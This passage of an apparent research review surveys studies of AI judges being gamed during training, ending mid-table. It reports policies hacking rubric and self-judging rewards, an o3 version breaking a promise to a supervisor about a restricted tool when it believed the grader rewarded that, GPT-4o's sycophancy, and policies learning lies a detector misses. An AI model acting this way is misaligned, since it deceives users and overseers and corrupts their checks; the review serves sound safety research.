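In mathematics, an answer key can replace the gold judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer grade-school problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model towards the kind of answer it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted on 1,319 test questions had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20.

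When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the pass rate did not inflate, so the judge's verdicts had caused the inflation. The wrong answers that passed after training on those verdicts were shorter on average than those that had passed before. They were neatly structured and their errors were in the arithmetic, so a filter for padding or odd formatting would have missed them.

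Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. This matters for how widely the result applies. If A is the policy's accuracy, then

pass rate = A × share of correct answers accepted + (1 − A) × share of wrong answers accepted

The pass rate can exceed the policy's accuracy, A, by at most 1 − A, because only wrong answers can inflate it. When the policy was allowed to reason, it got 84% right before training, and the gap after training was only about nine percentage points. A model that judges its own answers is therefore most vulnerable to this inflation on tasks it usually fails.

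Judges from other families didn't solve the problem. The table shows the share of the policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted before and after training in one run. Only the first judge supplied the reward.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
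| Unanimous vote of the first three | 44% | 55% |

Across three runs, the unanimous vote accepted an average of 65% after training. Using that vote as the reward raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73% on a smaller set of questions. Acceptance by a fourth judge, not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Taking a vote among judges helps when they make different mistakes. Zhou argues that judges shown an answer without a reference all respond to how plausible it looks. Training finds answers that look plausible to all of them, so adding more judges of the same kind doesn't stop the policy from exploiting this shared weakness.

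Gaming did not always occur, even in this set-up. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the pass rate inflated in three of five runs and stayed about level in the other two.

### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Zhou then asked the judge to work out the answer independently and reject the policy's answer if uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%. Both figures come from a set of 128 questions, and the judge could see the policy's answer throughout both times.

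The likely explanation is anchoring. When the judge only checks an answer, that answer influences its working, and it tends to reproduce the same result. If it commits to its own answer first, it can wrongly accept the policy's only when both made exactly the same mistake. The judge solved 93% of these problems when working alone, so an independent judge should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. The 71.9% acceptance rate is far higher, which is strong evidence that the first check wasn't independent. People show a similar weakness when they see an AI's verdict before forming their own view.

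The method also worked as a reward. Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then rewarded the policy if their answers matched. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In this short training, the method prevented gaming, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

Having the judge commit to its own answer first requires a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that a program can match, which rules out many of the tasks for which developers want AI critics. Zhou's experiments on code illustrate the first requirement. When the judge's favourite of 16 programs was selected, the judge passed far more of the selected programs than actually worked. Committing first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a judge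 with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

An essay or a piece of advice has no single answer to match. Zhou suggests that a judge might commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but did not try this. The method also requires the judge's mistakes to differ from the policy's. Because it in effect marks the policy against the judge's own answer, it can't reward the policy for solving a problem the judge can't solve.

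### How a policy exploits a rubric

For open-ended answers, many developers use rubrics. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a rubric judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias here means anything the judge rewards other than quality, such as length or flattery. A policy is then hacking the reward when training raises the part of its score that comes from bias while its true quality stays flat or falls.

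Developers normally see only the total score, so Wang and colleagues added a bias they could measure. One judge scored each answer as usual, and another added a bonus if the answer had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. For each feature, they trained a Qwen3 policy on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions.

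The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It started sooner when good answers already tended to contain the favoured feature, probably because rewarding good answers then made the feature more common too. In instruction following, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training, and the policy began exploiting the bonus at step 116. Self-praise was much less common in good answers, and the policy didn't begin exploiting that bonus until step 478.

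Within 100 steps of the policy discovering a feature, the share of answers containing it rose by at least 40 percentage points for most features. The layout spread more slowly. Even when asked for it, the policy could produce it only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

Training with an added bias could leave the policy worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the added bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. These biases were artificial and chosen to be simple, and the judge used as a proxy for true quality presumably had biases of its own.

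Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed the same divergence without adding a bias. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and much more expensive model, graded the policy on separate benchmarks. On difficult medical questions, the score Claude gave the largest policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

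Late in training, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts, so one template can earn reward on all of them.

Rubric dropout makes such templates less reliable. At each step, the researchers left out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria for each prompt. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. The table gives Claude's average scores for the largest policy over steps 400 to 600.

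| Criteria left out | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With about half the criteria left out, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were only slightly higher with dropout, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would get most of the benefit without it. But finding the peak requires a gold judge, and dropout reduces the loss from missing it.

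Leaving out similar criteria together worked even better. If three criteria measure the same thing and each is removed independently with a 50% chance, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Removing them as a group raises that to 50%. By contrast, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a policy's answers produced a lower gold score than ordinary training. Yang and colleagues suggest that this concentrated the reward on the criteria the policy was learning to game.

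### Which weakness will the policy find?

A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted the first one a policy would exploit by multiplying two quantities that developers can measure before training:

exposure = how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of its answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about six undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers earns less than one. Training reinforces the first pattern much sooner, although the second fools the judge more reliably.

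The researchers tested this on mathematics problems. Their judges had the correct answers, but some still accepted empty answers or bare claims that the answer was correct. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers taught the policy 14 such patterns in varying amounts. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy went on to exploit a pattern, and the first one it exploited was always the one it had been taught most. In just six of those 12 runs, that pattern was also the one that fooled the judge most often.

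The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was again a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a 97.9%-accurate judge in all three runs, but exploited a related 93.3%-accurate judge in only one. The more accurate judge was much easier to fool with some of the planted patterns.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Training rewards each answer relative to others for the same prompt, so a fake answer gains little on an easy problem, where most answers earn the reward. On a hard problem, it may be the only answer in its group to earn the reward. Lyu and colleagues estimate that this made a successful fake about 2.6 times as influential. This pattern fits Zhou's finding that tasks near the limit of a policy's ability are the most dangerous.

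Blocking one weakness before training didn't prevent gaming in any of four runs. In two of them, blocking the pattern that most often fooled the judge didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first. In the other two, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run, and the policy switched to a different one with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

These results come from a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and a known list of patterns. Without the preliminary teaching, the patterns were extremely rare, and the policy exploited none of them within 300 steps. The formula predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that fooled the judge more often.

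### When a policy learns to pursue the grader's approval

The policies described so far could have learned their tricks simply because those tricks scored well. A capable policy might learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The grader can be a reward model, an AI judge or any other automatic process that scores the model.

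Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) explains that a model can hack a reward through a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader. A reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. This makes it hard to identify, because it gives the same answers as a model that wants to do what its developers intend.

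The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards some behaviour while the developers want the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is then

grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it − rate when the developers want it

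A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers put the information in training documents because a capable model might recognise a test if the information appeared in its prompt.

Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but then couldn't finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

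Another experiment compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. The average gap on a choice of coding style was 33 points for the original and 86 for the reward-hacking version. The gap changed much less in a similar version of another model, Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's view that this model had absorbed the hacking less deeply.

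The o3 results come from one training run and don't describe the released model. They also don't link reward-seeking to AI judges in particular, since a policy could learn the same tendency from tests scored by a program. But they suggest that correcting a judge may have a limited effect. Højmark and colleagues point out that further training might change only what a reward-seeking model believes the grader rewards. The model would then behave well where it expected that grader's approval, but perhaps not elsewhere.

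### What sets the speed of gaming?

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) examined why policies game some judges faster than others. It found more support for the judge's own weakness as the explanation than for the policy being more capable than the judge. Wang trained two small policies on grade-school mathematics against eight judges, none of which changed during training or saw the correct answers.

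The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which had 0.5 billion parameters and solved 33% of test problems before training. The second column gives the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Wang measured how far the policy had fooled a judge by the increase in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, as a percentage of the largest possible increase.

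| Judge | Ability to tell right from wrong | Steps until 30% fooled | Fooled by steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 98% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 13 | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 19 | 83% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 85% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 37% | 33% |

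The policy generally took longer to fool better judges, and fooled them less thoroughly in the end. But even the best judge produced no lasting gain in the policy's accuracy. The judge may not be the reason, because rewarding this policy directly for correct answers didn't detectably improve it either. The larger policy's accuracy rose by about five percentage points with direct rewards, but didn't detectably improve with any judge.

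To test the alternative explanation, Wang compared two pairings. The gap in ability between judge and policy was wider for the smaller policy with the 3B Qwen judge than for the larger policy with the 7B judge. If the gap were the main cause, the smaller policy should have taken longer to fool its judge, but it got halfway to fooling it completely 3.5 times sooner. This is evidence against that explanation, but with only 12 combinations of policy and judge, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. A judge's ability was fairly clearly linked to how thoroughly policies fooled it, but the link with how quickly they did so was weaker and could have been due to chance. In nearly all the combinations the judge was at least as large as the policy, so the study provides little evidence about judges overseeing much stronger models.

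A judge can look safe until the policy learns to exploit its weakness, so a short run with no visible exploitation is weak evidence about a longer one. Yang and colleagues' medical policy was still improving at step 200, and Liu and colleagues' policies took 700 steps or more to learn their most effective trick. These figures don't establish a safe limit, because the number of answers per step differs between studies.

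Updating the judge should slow gaming, since the policy then has to find new weaknesses. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that dividing the same distance d among k successive reward models, refitted at regular intervals, would add β × d × log k to the true reward. At the distance where a single reward model would reach its peak, using three would roughly double the gain. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good for the current policy as the first was for the original one.

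The size of the benefit in practice is unknown, because none of these experiments compares a fixed judge with one that developers keep retraining on the policy's latest answers. Lyu and colleagues' results with blocked patterns suggest that a single repair helps only briefly. Liu and colleagues recommend continually changing the judge, including by training it on the policy's tricks and rewriting its prompts and rubrics. This requires someone to notice each new trick, which the gold judge in their own experiment failed to do.

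## Does a human judge between critic and policy prevent gaming?

A policy can exploit an AI judge for hundreds of steps before anyone notices, and Liu and colleagues noticed only by reading the policy's answers. A human rater advised by an AI critic reads those answers as part of the job, but this may not prevent gaming, because the rater may repeat what the critic says and the rater's verdicts reach the policy only through a reward model.

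### Why a person might be harder to game

A rater can overrule the critic and can notice that an answer is absurd even if no criterion mentions the problem. A trick that fools the critic may therefore not fool the rater.

Human raters also give the policy much less to learn from, because they never see most of its answers. An AI judge that supplies the reward directly scores every answer, so if one in a thousand fools it, training immediately rewards that answer and makes the trick more common. Wen and colleagues point out that the policy's reward comes from a stand-in for the person, so to fool people the policy has to learn a trick that works on both the stand-in and them. They add that a trick that fools only the stand-in does less harm, because people will reject the result when they see it.

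But this distance can also make gaming easier. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models fitted to more comparisons withstood more optimisation, so a reward model trained on fewer human verdicts can be easier to exploit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are also often collected offline, so nobody can reject the policy's new behaviour until the next round of labelling.

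### How deference changes the weakest point

The other weakness is that a rater who defers to the critic passes on its blind spots. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Answers can contain two kinds of flaw. The critic misses flaw A 90% of the time and flaw B 5% of the time. A person working alone misses A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. With probability d, the person adopts the critic's verdict, and otherwise they judge for themselves. The chance that each flaw gets through is then

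flaw A: 0.4 × (1 − d) + 0.9 × d = 0.4 + 0.5d

flaw B: 0.6 × (1 − d) + 0.05 × d = 0.6 − 0.55d

If the reward model copies these verdicts accurately and the policy can produce either flaw equally easily, training favours whichever flaw gets through more often. The larger of the two numbers is therefore the one that matters.

| How often the person defers | Flaw A gets through | Flaw B gets through | Worst case | Average |
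|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 60% | 60% | 50.0% |
| 19% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 49.5% |
| Half the time | 65% | 32.5% | 65% | 48.8% |
| Always | 90% | 5% | 90% | 47.5% |

A little deference helps because the critic is better than the person at catching flaw B. The best value of d is about 0.19, where the two flaws get through equally often. If the person defers more than 40% of the time, the worst case is worse than with no critic. Full deference is equivalent to using the critic as a direct reward signal, with the added expense of employing the person.

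Developers could overlook this if they look only at average accuracy. When both flaws are equally common in a test set, the average improves slightly as the person defers more to the critic (last column). A developer who chose the arrangement by average accuracy would therefore choose full deference, and the policy would then learn to produce answers with flaw A. The experiments on over-reliance mostly measured averages on a fixed set of answers, so they can't show how large this effect is in practice.

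In this example, it works better to have the person and the critic judge separately and let either veto an answer. A flaw then gets through only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, flaw A gets through 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the time and flaw B 3% of the time. Even if their errors overlapped as much as possible, flaw A would get through only 40% of the time.

The veto also causes more false alarms. If the critic and the person each wrongly reject 10% of good answers, together they reject 19%. And the veto works only if the person judges separately. If half the time they accept an answer because the critic found nothing wrong with it, flaw A gets through 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 63% of the time, which is worse than with the person alone.

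### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained two matched policies, one on the verdicts of people advised by a critic and the other on the same critic's verdicts. The closest comparisons, such as Lee and colleagues', used labels from people who had no critic to help them. They measured the quality of the trained policies but did not test for the point at which each kind of feedback fails.

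A direct test would train several copies of one policy, each with the same labeling budget, until a gold judge's scores began to fall. It would also need a group trained on unassisted human labels, to separate the human's effect from the critic's. Without such a test, the evidence comes from studies of separate parts of the process.

### Can a policy learn to fool people through a stand-in?

Wen and colleagues tested whether tricks that a policy learns against a stand-in for human judges also work on people. Their raters had no critic, so the study shows how much human judges protect against gaming on their own.

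In the reading task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other was trained on general preferences between chatbot answers.

For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. They watched people check programs, found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each, and rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This crude stand-in predicted a person's verdict nearly as well as another person's verdict did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63. Actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

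Students judged the programs, and 35 freelancers judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each answer. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
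|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

Training raised the raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. Raters judging programs spent slightly longer on those written after training and wrote slightly more tests, but the incorrect programs had become harder to read and tended to pass those tests. In the reading task, the trained policy defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Rewarding actual correctness instead made the policy mislead people far less often, which suggests that errors in the original reward, a stand-in for correctness, were responsible.

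The doubts about this paper matter a great deal here because, according to the ICLR blog post by Chandna and colleagues, the reward models in the reading task never saw the story. They could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The policy saw only part of the story, so it had little to gain except by being persuasive.

Wen and colleagues defend this choice in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique. They say they withheld the story to simulate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that cutting off long inputs is common in training software. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper didn't mention the restriction, and that judges in the earlier work that inspired this design had other sources of information.

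Chandna and colleagues also ran a version with a newer model in which they restored the missing-information problems. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the policy failed to learn the task, but the hacking may also have depended on the older model or the way the researchers prompted it. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

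The evidence suggests that a policy can learn to fool people when it is trained against a stand-in for them that can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. How often this happens in well-run training is unclear, but using critics as advisers could accidentally create the same condition. Suppose a rater follows up on a critique, finds that a cited source doesn't exist, and marks the answer down. The reward model normally sees only the prompt and the answer, so if false citations look just like real ones, it can still only score how plausible the answer sounds.

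### The GPT-4o episode

A well-known failure of a released model also involved human approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) defines sycophancy as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

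*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

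People had several chances to stop the update. A small group of users tried it before release, and their ratings and usage suggested they liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations mostly looked good. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

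No critic was advising the users in this episode, so it wasn't the advisory arrangement. The users were also rating answers to their own questions, which gave them a personal reason to prefer answers that agreed with them. Chandna and colleagues stress that paid raters are in a different position. Still, the episode shows that a reward based on real people's ratings can be easy to exploit. Experts were the ones who noticed something wrong, and OpenAI treated their opinion as one signal among several. It has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when user tests look good, which brings the experts closer to having a veto.

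The episode is weak evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separates their effects. A small result in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) also points the other way. Papadatos and Freedman used Starling-RM, a reward model trained entirely on AI-generated preferences, to choose the best of several answers, and its choices became less sycophantic as the number of answers increased. They suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided a bias that comes directly from human raters, but note that the model that generated the preferences was itself prone to sycophancy. They describe these experiments as preliminary, and a model trained against Starling-RM was marginally more sycophantic than before training.

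### What happens when labellers get a lie detector?

The experiments that come closest to testing a policy trained under the advisory arrangement use a lie detector instead of a written critique. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a detector that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an answer, and flags answers that are probably lies. Their dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI whether anything unusual has happened lately. The deceptive answer is no, although the AI's records show that the company's app had recommended unsuitable content to children.

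The labellers were simulated. A cheap labeller tended to prefer the lie, but if the detector flagged an answer, a more careful and expensive reviewer judged it. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving ordinary labellers a "deception alarm" is equivalent, with one person in both roles. Under their rule, an unflagged lie beat the truth in 73% of comparisons, and a flagged lie did so in about 12%. They trained policies on these labels, in the main experiments by fitting a reward model and using reinforcement learning. The detector influenced the labels but never scored the policy during training.

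The trained policy lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught only 57%. It lied that often even though, under the labelling rule, labels based on the weaker detector would still favour the truth about 62% of the time. The policy could learn to produce the kind of lie the detector missed rather than the average lie, much as training finds flaw A in the illustration.

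Three conditions favoured honesty:

- The detector caught most lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend a rate above 90%. Below about 70 to 75%, reinforcement learning usually produced a policy that lied most of the time.
- A strong penalty kept the policy close to an honest starting model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, strengthening this penalty brought the rate of lying towards zero. It mattered much less when the detector caught 90%.
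- The policy learned from a fixed set of answer pairs and didn't try out new answers of its own. Policies trained in this way lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

A high detection rate works because very few undetected lies remain in the labels, so the reward model hardly learns that labellers prefer them. Cundy and Gleave emphasise that the incentive to lie remains, because the best-rewarded answer is a lie that nobody catches. When they gave the reward model more exact information about the labellers' preferences, the policies generally became more deceptive, because the reward model also reproduced the labellers' mistakes more precisely.

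Cundy and Gleave also found that the detector still rated many of the deceptive policy's answers as more suspicious than truthful ones, though not suspicious enough to flag. A stricter threshold could have caught many of them, but it would also have raised more false alarms. The researchers therefore advise developers to keep some monitoring out of training.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with much larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the training data, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend held when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, although the researchers ran few experiments with the largest model.

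There was reason to expect the opposite result, because at lower detection rates, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies. Larger policies offset this because they were more honest before reinforcement learning began. The favourable trend therefore depends partly on how honest the policy is at the start, and 14% is still a high rate of undetected lies.

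Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried removing the careful reviewer from this stage and giving every flagged answer a low reward. If the detector caught at least 90% of lies, about 10 to 20% of the policy's answers were undetected lies with or without the reviewer. Human review of flagged answers therefore added no detectable protection against deception in this set-up, which makes sense because the reviewer never saw the lies that the detector missed.

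A reviewer can still overrule the detector when it wrongly flags a truthful answer. This becomes important when the detector was trained on different data from the policy. In such cases, false-alarm rates were above 30% for Qwen models and above 50% in some tests of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The data contained no measure of how helpful an answer was, so the study can't show what a policy loses when training punishes so many truthful answers. Real labellers might also start ignoring a detector that raises false alarms this often, which the simulated labellers could not do.

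Using a detector only for labelling isn't enough to prevent evasion. Hollinsworth and colleagues say it avoids the evasion that can occur when a detector's score is part of the reward, but Cundy and Gleave used their detectors only for labelling, and the weaker ones still produced evasive policies. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which a strong enough penalty prevented evasion even though detectors contributed directly to the reward. These weren't matched experiments, but they suggest that the detector's accuracy and the limits on how far the policy can move matter whether the detector is used for labelling or directly in the reward.

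Both lie-detector studies heavily simplify human judgment. Their labellers follow a fixed rule, every comparison pairs a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and the lies always contradict something in the conversation. Real preference data contains many comparisons in which both answers are honest or both are wrong.

### Can a critic learn to persuade its judge?

In the advisory arrangement, the critic can do the gaming as well as the policy. A critic trained on human ratings can get high ratings for critiques that sound right when the rater can't check whether they are.

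Current models are very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations, mostly about British political issues. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash prizes. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap.

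The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply on average, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

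People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A critique is also a list of claims, so if raters react as these participants did, a long critique could persuade them whether or not its points were sound.

There is good reason to expect raters to do better than these participants, who were discussing opinions, most of which have no agreed answer, and hadn't been asked to check anything. A rater can test a claim about a program. The effects on opinion faded from 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, but this doesn't help with training labels, because raters record their verdicts while the critique is still fresh.

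The researchers had instructed these models to persuade. An earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, comes closer to testing the effect of rewarding persuasion. They fitted a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For two open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Most of the commercial models they tested gained much less.

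False claims did not seem to make the replies more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. The replies seem to have become less accurate because they made more claims. A critic trained on human approval could therefore become less reliable even if training never rewarded falsehood itself. Choosing among 12 replies is mild optimisation compared with hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, and nobody has measured how reliable a critic would remain after that much training on real raters' approval.

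An experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests that judging and persuading are separate skills. It trained a critic with access to the right answers, using two different rewards. The critic learned to judge solutions reasonably well when rewarded for judging them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing an AI judge of the correct verdict. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, and the judge wasn't a person. The second reward was still safer than rewarding the judge's approval alone, because the critic earned nothing for convincing the judge of something false.

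Developers can offer that protection only where they know the right answer. Elsewhere, they could limit the length of critiques, since a similar limit removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. Shorter critiques would also be easier for raters to check. But CriticGPT found more real bugs when it could make more comments, so a strict limit would leave raters to find some faults on their own.

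## Can a critic advise an AI judge inside the training loop?

A critic can also advise a separate AI judge. The critic argues against an answer, the judge reads both the answer and the argument, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward. This is a form of the direct arrangement, but the judge gets the kind of help that human raters get in the advisory arrangement. The critic can provide this help for every answer the policy writes during training.

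### Origins in debate and prover-verifier games

The design comes from debate, a training method for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether the last point is valid, rather than compare every destination.

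Short debates can settle large questions because the agents choose which point to dispute. Suppose one agent states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the other thinks the count is wrong. The first agent gives a count for each half of the range, and the second says which half contains the error. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

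Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say researchers have to test for each kind of task. They also expect human time to be scarce, so they suggest having a reward model judge most debates.

Later experiments mostly used AI judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training models to win debates about reading passages made an AI judge more accurate, while training them to persuade the judge without an opponent did not. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate improves a policy's own answers.

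Prover-verifier games also train the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large model solves grade-school mathematics problems in two roles. It earns reward as a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convince a small verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on both kinds of solution, including those that fooled earlier verifiers.

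The sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds to find convincing wrong solutions. Larger verifiers were generally harder to fool, but a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. The method needs known answers to train the verifier and reward the provers, so it doesn't directly solve the problem of judging work that nobody can check.

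### A generator and a critic with opposite rewards

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) did without known answers during training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used competition mathematics problems, whose answers they kept for measuring the results. Each round of the game has four steps:

1. A generator writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
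2. A critic reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six verdicts favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

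One policy, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles and learned from both rewards. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the policy for most of the training.

The table shows the highest accuracy the generator reached on problems outside the training set.

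| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
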